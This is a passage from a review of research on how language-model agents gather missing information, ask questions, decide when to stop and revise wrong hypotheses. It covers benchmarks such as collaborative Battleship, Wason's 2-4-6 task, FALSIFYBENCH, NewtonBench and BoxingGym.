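| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% | 97% → 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% | 95% → 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% | 98% → 56% |

Newer models lose almost nothing on code when instructions are split. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on code and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97% to 68%. On database queries with split instructions, the newer models do no better than those two, which scored 46% and 44%. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule, scoring only the final reply.

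On the database tasks, however, five of the eight models, including one small enough to run on a single machine, each solved 45 or 46 of 107. Such close scores from models of different strength suggest a shared obstacle in the tasks or the grading. The simulated user is probably not the cause, since 98.6% of the 2,317 checked messages that carried task facts conveyed them properly.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of extra conversation that adds nothing to the task. They had the user ask two questions about a requirement, such as why the number of bags matters, without changing it. Average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points.

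Scores also drop in longer work with tools. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on arithmetic and from 86% to 80% on software repair. The simulated users revealed facts gradually, but they also revised earlier details and switched tasks, so the drops cannot be attributed to withheld facts alone.

### Tests before a decision

Doctors face this problem in ordinary practice, because they have to decide which questions are worth asking and which tests are worth ordering. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The model or doctor starts with a short summary of the case. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. Each visit and test has a price.

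OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, diagnosed about 79% of cases correctly. Nori and colleagues then ran it inside a harness that had it simulate a panel of doctors who debate the likely diagnoses and weigh the cost of each test. Accuracy was about the same, at 80%, but the cost of testing fell by 70%. Without the harness, then, o3 gathered enough information to diagnose most cases but spent more on tests than it needed to. Practising doctors averaged 20%, but they worked without colleagues or reference works. The main results compare the model with doctors rather than with the same model given the whole case file, so they do not show how much accuracy it lost by having to request information.

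Fang and Ke (2025) also changed the agent's procedure in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*. Their method, InfoSeeker, prompts a model to plan and run diagnostic trials and summarise the findings before planning for the goal. In one block-stacking task, the agent has a one-block inventory. In the basic version the agent is told what the inventory contains, and in the other version it has to check.

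With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a planner that wrote a new plan after each failure solved 86% of tasks when it knew the contents and 0% when it did not, while InfoSeeker fell from 82% to 62%. With GPT-4o, the planner fell from 56% to 4% and InfoSeeker from 84% to 34%. When Fang and Ke warned the Gemini planner that its information might be incomplete, it still solved only 12%. The planner failed mainly because it did not look for the missing information, and a prompt that made looking a separate step corrected much of this.

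InfoSeeker had no advantage when there were several stacks to arrange. It solved 34% of the tasks with hidden contents, and the planner solved 36%. With GPT-4o, the planner solved 50% and InfoSeeker 26%. The size of the benefit also depends on the limit set for each trial. The single-stack figures come from trials limited to 100 actions. When trials were limited to one minute instead, the planner using Gemini solved 62% and InfoSeeker 98%.

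InfoSeeker's most striking result, from another task, is less useful here. In that task, a robot arm misses every target by the same distance. With Gemini, the planner fell from 98% in the basic version, where the arm works correctly, to 2% with the faulty arm, while InfoSeeker fell from 100% to 80%. No version gives the agent the size of the error, so the drop combines the difficulty of discovering the fault with the difficulty of working around it. Both models are also far behind current ones, which may need less prompting to run a test.

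### Rankings with and without the facts

*GSM-Agent* gives one reason to doubt that finding facts is just another use of general reasoning ability. If it were, models should rank in much the same order with or without the facts. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored close to 100% when they were given the documents, but when they had to search, GPT-5 solved 67% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%. However, scores so close to 100% could hide a real difference in reasoning.

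In the planning study, GLM-5.3 Flash planned better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when given all the facts, but worse without them. The 95% intervals for their interactive losses do not overlap (0.70 to 0.93 for DeepSeek and 0.94 to 1.00 for GLM), though each model had only one run per task. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second in both conditions, so general ability still matters a good deal.

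Split instructions produced larger reversals in model rankings. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with the complete instruction and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95%. With the split instruction, Gemini fell to 36% and Llama only to 71%. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and likewise found that models with better scores on complete instructions did not necessarily lose less on split ones. These reversals concern how well models wait for information and use replies, and ranking models by how well they ask questions may give a different order. No study here tests the same models on both.

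The harness can also change how models rank. In the software tasks of Tack and colleagues, Grok 4.20 fell from 84% to 0% while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. The researchers attribute such collapses to agents running out of tool calls or time, and they allowed Grok 100 tool calls per turn but DeepSeek 200. These limits weaken the evidence that the change in ranking reflects a separate ability.

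## Experiments on choosing what to find out

An agent's final score depends on both how well it searched for information and what happened afterwards. Some researchers therefore score the search separately, looking at what the agent asks, what resources it uses to get the answer, and when it stops. They need a standard for comparison, such as the best possible question, the play of human volunteers, or what is achievable with full knowledge of the map. Such standards are easiest to calculate in small artificial worlds, so most of this evidence comes from games.

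### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) turns the board game Battleship into a cooperative game for two players. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on an 8×8 board. One player, the Captain, starts with a blank board and on each turn either fires at a tile or asks a question. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no, so the Captain cannot just ask where the ships are. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible.

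The researchers first recruited 42 people and put them in 21 pairs. Each pair played six games and swapped roles between games, which gave 126 games on 18 boards. Players earned a bonus for every hit and lost part of it for every miss. Pairs that asked more questions tended to shoot more accurately (a correlation of 0.68). Language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards, three times each, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

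### One question on a small board

Grand and colleagues scored each question by its information gain, adjusted for a Spotter who sometimes makes mistakes:

information gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, given what the Captain knows, and ε is the chance that the Spotter gives the wrong answer. H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The first term measures how uncertain the Captain is about the reply. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's errors. The researchers set ε to 0.1 for all the models, so the best possible question gains 0.531 bits.

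On a 3×3 board, a single ship two tiles long has 12 possible positions, six horizontal and six vertical. Four of them include the centre tile, and two include the top-left corner. For a question about the centre tile, p is 1/3, so the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.367. The gain is H(0.367) − H(0.1) ≈ 0.948 − 0.469 = 0.479 bits. The last column of the table assumes that the Spotter is always right and that the Captain then fires at the best tile.

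| Question | Chance that the true answer is yes | Information gain with 10% errors | Chance that the next shot hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1/3 |
| Is the ship horizontal? | 1/2 | 0.531 bits | 1/3 |
| Is part of the ship on the centre tile? | 1/3 | 0.479 bits | 1/2 |
| Is part of the ship on the top-left tile? | 1/6 | 0.315 bits | 1/2 |

The question about direction gains the most information possible because it halves the number of possible positions. It doesn't improve the next shot, though, since the best tile is still in only a third of the positions that remain. The answer may help later, once the Captain combines it with others. The corner question gains much less information but raises the chance of an immediate hit to 1/2.

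### Models, people and Bayesian help

The targeting score in the next table is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit a ship and the share of ship tiles that the Captain found, so a perfect score is 1. The second row shows the results of a simple program that asks no questions and always fires at the tile most likely to hold a ship.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Information gain per question | Questions with no gain |
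|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 bits | 3% |
| Program without questions | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 bits | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 bits | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 bits | 0.2% |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, asked about as many questions as people did, but it asked better questions and took better shots. The two weaker models used nearly all the questions they were allowed, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask them at the start of the game, before any shot had narrowed the possibilities. A program that never asks questions did as well as people, so human performance is a fairly modest standard.

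Grand and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of help based on Bayesian probability. To improve the questions, the model proposed several, and a program tested each on a large sample of possible boards and kept the one with the highest gain. To improve the shots, the program tracked which boards fitted the answers so far and fired at the tile most likely to be a hit. To decide whether to ask or shoot, it compared the chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the expected chance after the best question, and asked only if the discounted chance was higher.

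Better questions alone almost doubled Llama 4 Scout's information gain, to 0.469 bits, but raised its targeting score only from 0.367 to 0.393. Better shots alone raised the score to 0.685. With better questions, better shots and the timing rule together, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.764 and GPT-4o scored 0.782. On matched boards, both then beat people about 82% of the time and beat GPT-5 67% of the time. GPT-5 barely improved with better questions and shots, from 0.716 to 0.722. The researchers did not test it with the timing rule because of the cost.

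About 0.25 of Llama 4 Scout's total improvement of 0.40 comes from letting the program choose the shots, which scores 0.614 without any questions. Adding the model's own questions raises the score to 0.685, better questions raise it to 0.741, and better timing adds the last 0.02. The timing rule checks only whether a question helps the next shot. On the 3×3 board, if the three questions in the table were the candidates, it would pick the one about direction for its high gain, then fire because the answer would not help the next shot, even though either of the other two questions would have been worth asking first.

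The same methods helped in *Guess Who?*, where the player has eight yes/no questions to identify one of 100 characters. Seven questions would be enough if each one split the remaining characters evenly. Llama 4 Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. In both games, though, a program can generate or list every possible answer, and the researchers could write the Battleship program by hand.

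### Exploring a map through a small window

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine models on a text map of 19×21 cells. Unlike a Captain, who can ask about any part of the board, the agent has to move to see more of the map. Each move reveals the 5×5 area around the agent, and revealed cells stay on the map. The agent always knows where it is. In one task it has 400 moves to reveal the whole map, and in another it has to reach a marked goal. The models were not allowed to write code or use a planning program. The table gives the average share of the map that agents revealed on three layouts, with no worked examples in the prompt.

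| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 16% | 16% |

Six of the nine models did worse than random moves on the first two layouts. They tended to move up and to the right, got stuck in a corner, and sometimes looped for more than 100 moves. The prompt may have made the loops harder to escape, because it showed only the current map, the previous one and the last move, which gave a model little evidence that it was going in circles. The history was kept this short because longer ones had confused the models in earlier trials.

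GPT-5 reached the goal in every run, in an average of 26, 48 and 32 moves on the three layouts. The shortest possible routes take 26, 25 and 24 moves, but even a perfect explorer would take some wrong turns without the full map. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out standard route-planning programs. A comparison with them would have shown how many of GPT-5's 23 extra moves on the medium layout were avoidable. They also think it plausible that the OpenAI models had seen related tasks in training.

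### Paying for information

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a grid game where looking around uses energy. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees a 5×5 area, and some of what it sees is wrong. It can use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal nearby cells whose contents are still undetermined. Hazards spread, moves sometimes fail, and certain tiles follow rules that the agent has to discover by trial. Conditions also change during the game. For instance, the agent jumps to a fixed spot every 50 steps, and looking around can later require more energy.

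Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of the top four models changes with the size of the grid. Chance could explain most of this, though Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take it as a sign that different strategies suit different conditions. With 50 games each, two equally good models that win about 40% of the time would differ by more than 19 points in one comparison out of 20. Comparing every pair of the top four at each of the three grid sizes gives 18 comparisons, and only one shows a gap that large (42% against 22% on the 8×8 grid).

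The models differed more clearly in how they spent their energy. GPT-5 mini used energy to get information early in the game far more than the other leading models did, and its wins took the fewest steps, an average of 42 on the largest grid compared with 85 for GPT-5.2. But these averages leave out lost games, so a model that wins only the easy ones will look fast. Qwen3-235B rarely looked around, used up its energy trying out unknown tiles, and won one game in 150. The study has no ideal strategy to compare with, so it cannot establish whether any model gathered too much information or too little.

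### When to stop searching

In principle, an agent should stop when no later stopping point would leave it better off after paying for the extra searches. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves a version of this rule for an agent that makes tool calls in a fixed order and knows what each stopping point is worth. Real agents have to estimate that. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out a case in which the agent can either keep searching for a missing fact or ask a person. A successful search saves the cost of asking and of waiting for the reply, so another search is worth making as long as

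chance of success × (cost of asking + expected cost of waiting) > cost of the search.

If the penalty is 3 for asking, 2 for waiting and 1 for a search, the agent should search until its chance of success falls below 20%. The paper proves that an optimal agent can simply search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask.

Both rules depend on the agent judging well what information is still missing. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The agent receives the summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper and writes queries to find the rest of the text. A query retrieves a passage when the two are close enough in meaning. With a fixed number of queries, the best agents found 42.5% of the passages in Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in survey papers.

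The researchers also showed six models the same partly complete collections and asked what share of the passages each one contained. Four of the six were less accurate than always guessing the average share. All six guessed too high when the collection was almost empty, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated a collection as nearly complete when most of it was missing. To be right 90% of the time, its estimates needed a margin of 74 percentage points either way. At that confidence level, an estimate of 100% would mean only that the collection had at least 26% of the passages. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, needed a margin of 38 points.

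An agent that trusted such estimates would often stop too early, confident that it had finished. The experiment does not show this happening, because the agents never chose when to stop. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite tendency and rarely rated a collection as nearly complete, even when it was.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from not knowing where the gaps are. When Kim and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B the outline of the article with the missing passages marked, it found 58% of the passages instead of 41%. The scores also depend on how strictly the system matches queries to passages. A query about the acceleration time of a Maserati retrieved the right passage at the chosen setting but nothing at a slightly stricter one.

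Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rated a source's results as useless but kept querying it. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Telling one of them, Qwen3-8B, that it was allowed to stop made it stop earlier, but regardless of the evidence. When agents were told their step limit, they stopped when they reached it. When the prompt included a running count of their own "useless" ratings, they did not use the count to decide when to stop.

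### Knowledge that does not reach the action

These agents had the judgment they needed but did not act on it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked instead for agents that complete a task without learning much about their surroundings. In their method, Task2Quiz, an agent first carries out tasks in a text game, such as fetching an object from a locked room. It then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a given box is locked. The benchmark has 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

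| Model, with its full history | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz, so task success is a poor guide to this quiz score. The way Liu and colleagues mark the quiz may explain part of this result. If an agent never went where it could have learned a fact, the correct answer to a question about that fact is "non-answerable". An agent that explores little will face more such questions, and can get them right by admitting it doesn't know.

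The marking also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. The models did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, with scores between 28% and 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute these low scores to a lack of exploration. But an agent that never tried the box could still have been marked correct by answering "non-answerable", so a wrong answer means the agent either misremembered what it had seen or claimed to know something it had not checked.

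To find out whether a model chose badly because it lacked information or because it didn't use information it had, researchers can examine its internal computations. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models on a 5×5 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal but sees only the four neighbouring cells. The study trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers a model computes while reading its prompt to estimate how far each possible move would leave the agent from the goal. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move while the probe picked a worse one in less than 2% of positions.

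This suggests that the models often had the information they needed and failed to use it. However, Luo and colleagues trained the probe on correct answers, so it may be computing the best move from map details that the model stores but never evaluates. They partly addressed this objection by altering the models' internal numbers in a way associated with better moves. Success on 100 test maps rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. But they still used the probe to select which move to favour, so the probe itself may account for part of the improvement.

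The experiment also provides little evidence about curiosity. It measures distance on the map the agent has seen so far and treats every unseen cell as open, so a move gets no credit for revealing something new. It tests whether agents use what they have found, and failing to do so was the main weakness of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o in Battleship.

### From small worlds to larger ones

Battleship has about a billion possible boards, and a program can sample from them to estimate how useful a question is. This let Grand and colleagues distinguish bad questions from bad shots. A study of real debugging would have trouble doing the same, because nobody can list all the possible causes of a fault in a large program.

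A model's score in one small environment may not predict its score in another. Luo and colleagues also tested their models in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. On the grid, the larger Qwen2.5 model reached the goal 58% of the time and the smaller one 13%, but in WebShop the larger model earned an average reward of only 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the smaller one. The larger model often browsed until it ran out of steps without buying anything, and doubling the limit to 30 steps did not close the gap.

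Tests in small worlds can also exaggerate an agent's weaknesses. Sandfuchs and colleagues banned code, but a coding agent could write a short program to search a maze. Battleship gives some idea of how much this matters. Models playing the Spotter were on average 14.7 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned step by step and then wrote a program to compute the answer than when they answered directly.

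The games are easier than real work in other ways. A Captain knows from the start that there are four ships and how long each is. Someone repairing software may find one fault, fix it, and have no reason to suspect a second.

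## Experiments on revising a wrong hypothesis

An agent can collect the right evidence and still keep its first hypothesis. In the crash example, printing the row would have been useless if the agent had seen the price there and kept looking for a missing one. An agent can also fail to revise its hypothesis because it never runs a test that could disprove it. A score for good questions doesn't detect the first failure, and a final score doesn't separate either failure from the ordinary difficulty of the task.

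Researchers can learn little about how a solver revises a wrong hypothesis from the tiger problem or Battleship, because the solver knows the possible answers from the start and only has to rule some out. Someone investigating an unfamiliar process has to invent the explanations, and the first few may all be wrong. To study revision, researchers therefore use tasks in which the early evidence suggests a plausible but wrong rule.

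### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known task of this kind in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. An experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". According to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 people got it right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually.

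People tended to guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers rising by two", and then to propose triples that fitted it. The table shows why these confirming tests could not help them.

| Triple | Fits the guess "even numbers rising by two" | Experimenter's answer | Effect on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | survives |
| 20-22-24 | yes | yes | survives |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | survives |
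| 1-2-3 | no | yes | refuted |

If the solver guesses "even numbers rising by two" and the true rule is "numbers in increasing order", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so testing such triples always gets a "yes". The solver can discover that the guess is wrong only by testing a triple that fits the true rule but not the guess.

Information gain gives the same result. Suppose the solver considers three rules equally likely: "even numbers rising by two", "any numbers rising by two" and "any increasing numbers". The sequence 8-10-12 fits all three, so testing it provides 0 bits of information. The sequence 1-2-3 fits only the third, so testing it provides 0.92 bits.

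Wason's participants whose first announcement was right made 1.79 tests that violated their guess for every confirming one, compared with 0.24 for the others. This means about 36% of the first group's tests were confirming, compared with about 81% of the second group's.

Klayman and Ha (1987) pointed out that a confirming test, which uses an example that fits the guess, can sometimes refute it. If the solver guesses "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers rising by two", the test 1-2-3 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. Triples outside the guess, such as 6-4-2, would always get the "no" that the solver expects. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses this analysis to work out which tests could refute a guess. The solver has to test inside a guess that is too broad and outside one that is too narrow.

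### Language models on rule-discovery tasks

Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 language models a version of Wason's task with new rules. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, any of which may be the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of three. The model has up to 45 turns. In each turn, it states its current guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule.

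The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", they instructed the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. With "Dual-Goal", they instructed it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not, so a "no" becomes evidence for the second rule. The table shows results for some of the models, with shares of confirming tests calculated from the published ratios.

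| Model | Rule found | Confirming tests | Rule found with Think-in-Opposites | Confirming tests with Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 60% | 78% | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 74% | 59% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% | 67% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 80% | 16% | 85% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These figures match the averages for the six models that reason at length before answering. For the other five models, the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the Dual-Goal prompt lowered it to 13%.

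Models that made fewer confirming tests generally found the rule more often, but other factors also mattered. QwQ-32B improved by nine points with Think-in-Opposites, although its share of confirming tests hardly changed. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised both its success rate and its share of confirming tests. The scoring is generous because a game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses is right.

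Learning to test hypotheses differently may help models on other tasks. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They then gave it problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. These totals include problems solved on the first attempt, so some of the gain may not come from better revision. A larger model improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

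*FALSIFYBENCH* replaces numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original task. A game might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), while the hidden category is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so the natural first guess is too narrow. A model can discover this by proposing three insects, but not by proposing three more vertebrates. Models had 20 turns to find the category in each of 100 games.

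GPT-5.2-Chat, a 2025 model, solved 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. GPT-OSS-120B was second at 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 41%, the most of any model without extended reasoning. In those models, 66% to 82% of tests were confirming. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved 12%.

The games also show that a solver that refutes its guess still has to find a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its guess with 59% of its tests, more than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games with 50%. When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had usually turned to the wrong kind of explanation. In 92% of its failed games, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as words starting with the same letter.

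Each model also judged its own proposals, so a weak model could receive wrong feedback. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of these judgments and found that errors had no clear effect on success. A bigger limitation is that every hidden category is broader than the examples suggest. A model that always tested outside its guess would do well here but badly when its guess was too broad. A fairer test of revision would also include games where the category is narrower than the examples suggest, without telling the solver which kind it was playing.

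### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated physics instead of word games. It takes 12 known laws, including those for gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, and changes their formulas, for example by replacing a multiplication with an addition or raising an exponent from 2 to 3. One or two changes produce an easy law, and further changes produce medium and hard ones. The textbook formula is then a natural but false first hypothesis, and an agent gets no credit for recalling it.

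For gravitation, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. If the exponent on distance is changed from 2 to 3, the force falls to an eighth, so two measurements are enough to refute Newton's law. An agent that varied only the distance would not detect other changes, such as adding the masses instead of multiplying them. It could detect that change by doubling one of two equal masses, which would raise the force by half instead of doubling it.

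Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, for 324 tasks in total. In the first, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a simple or complex system, and the agent receives the system's other equations and has to use them to infer the law from the system's behavior.

The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of tasks in which the submitted formula has the right structure, whatever the values of its constants. A language model makes this judgment and agrees with human experts 98.3% of the time. A second score measures how far the formula's predictions ŷ are from the true values y:

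error = √( mean of [log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1)]² )

A wrong formula may predict well over the range the agent measured, so symbolic accuracy and prediction error can diverge. As the researchers added more random noise to GPT-5-mini's measurements, its symbolic accuracy fell steadily, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks |
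|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% | 40% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 69% | 17% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 37% | 3% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

These models are all from 2025. They could often abandon the textbook formula when they could measure the law directly, but had much more trouble doing so when the law's effects were mixed with those of other equations.

Letting models run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 6% to 19% but unexpectedly lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 51% to 41% and GPT-5-mini's from 53% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models used code to fit a formula they already had and settled for one that was good enough. About 69% of GPT-5-mini's code was for fitting, and Gemini's reasoning contained relatively fewer phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" once it could use code. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Their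 explanation is plausible, since a fitting program can make a wrong formula look better by adjusting its constants, removing the mismatch that should have prompted a new idea.

*NewtonBench* tests revision only indirectly, because a model that guesses the altered law early gets the same score as one that starts with the textbook formula and abandons it. When the law can be measured directly, an agent could also choose a broad set of measurements in advance and analyze them at the end, like the solver with fixed look-ups in Example A.

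### Experiments on hidden statistical models

In many sciences, the same experiment gives different results each time. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with ten simulated settings, each based on a statistical model from a field such as ecology or psychology. The program draws the model's hidden parameters at random and uses them to generate the result of any experiment the agent requests.

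One setting concerns how people choose between money now and more money later. In the standard model, a reward R that arrives after D days feels worth R ÷ (1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience. The agent picks the two amounts and the delay, then sees which option the simulated person takes. A choice between 50 now and 100 in 30 days suggests whether k is above or below 1/30, the value at which the two options feel equal. The agent would learn almost nothing from offering 1 now or 100 tomorrow, since nearly everyone would wait.

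Gandhi and colleagues score the agent in three ways. They compare the information gain of each experiment with the best of 100 random ones. They have the agent predict new results after up to ten experiments, and rescale its error so that zero means it did no better than always predicting the average. Finally, the agent writes a short explanation for a second model that has seen none of the experiments, and they measure how well that model predicts.

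The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several smaller models, all of which are now old. After ten experiments, models that were told what they were studying often predicted less accurately than models given only unlabeled numbers. In some cases, the model had made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly around the center of a map, and kept it as more measurements came in. In the money setting, GPT-4o's error grew with more experiments. These patterns are tentative because each setting had only five runs.

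A version of the agent that could write statistical models and fit them to the data did no better overall. It tended to choose models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships. This resembles the problem with code in *NewtonBench*, because a program can find the best parameter values for a model but does not replace a model of the wrong kind.

The information score has a similar limitation. It measures how much an experiment reveals about the hidden numbers, assuming the right kind of model. An agent with the wrong kind of model first needs an experiment that exposes the mistake, but such an experiment earns no special credit. An agent can therefore score well without ever revising its theory.

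### Belief change in agents' traces

Researchers can observe revision directly by reading an agent's trace, the written record of its reasoning, actions and results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific settings. In one, the agent has to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding chemicals and watching for color changes. Others mainly require carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation.

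In a sample of the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps where the agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, gathered evidence, made a judgment, updated a belief or committed to an answer. It also marked which steps depended on which. The researchers then searched these annotations for patterns. On 25 traces that people also labeled, the model's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched each other.

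| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered a result and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it, so it does not show that agents ignored contrary evidence in the other 74%. Measuring how often agents revise in response to contrary evidence would require the share among traces that contain a contrary result, which the published percentages do not include.

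Unused results are also an uncertain sign of failure. They appeared in 82% of traces from the procedural settings, where the best agents scored close to perfect. They were less common, at 60% of traces, in the settings that required forming and testing hypotheses, yet even the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of these tasks. An unused result may matter little when the agent is following a reliable procedure.

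A further experiment started agents partway through an earlier successful run, with its actions and results already in their history. In procedural settings, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the success rate. On tasks such as identifying the metals, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. Good early evidence was apparently not enough for them to complete these tasks, although a nearly complete run may also reveal most of the answer.

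In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on *NewtonBench* and on a benchmark about enzyme reactions. In about a quarter of the failures they categorized, the agent recognized that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. The most common problem on *NewtonBench* was that the agent made claims its own data did not support, for example by misreading or inventing a result. On the enzyme benchmark, the agent most often failed because it explored too few possibilities.

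### Explicit belief tracking

One remedy is to keep the agent's beliefs outside the language model. In the Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder tested on the tiger problem, a separate program computes the probabilities, and the model receives only these. Its prompt leaves out earlier actions and observations, so it contains no early impression that the model could fail to revise.

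In the tiger problem, GPT-4o listened first only when it was given these probabilities. The researchers also disabled the part of the program that learns from sounds, so the probabilities stayed at 50-50. The agent was then still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. It evidently acted on the probabilities it received, so its success depended on their quality.

On the larger network task, the gain was in consistency rather than reward. The researchers found 24 pairs of histories that had different text but supported the same belief, and compared the actions each agent chose after them. Agents with exact probabilities typically chose the same way after both histories, while agents that kept a written note of their beliefs varied somewhat more.

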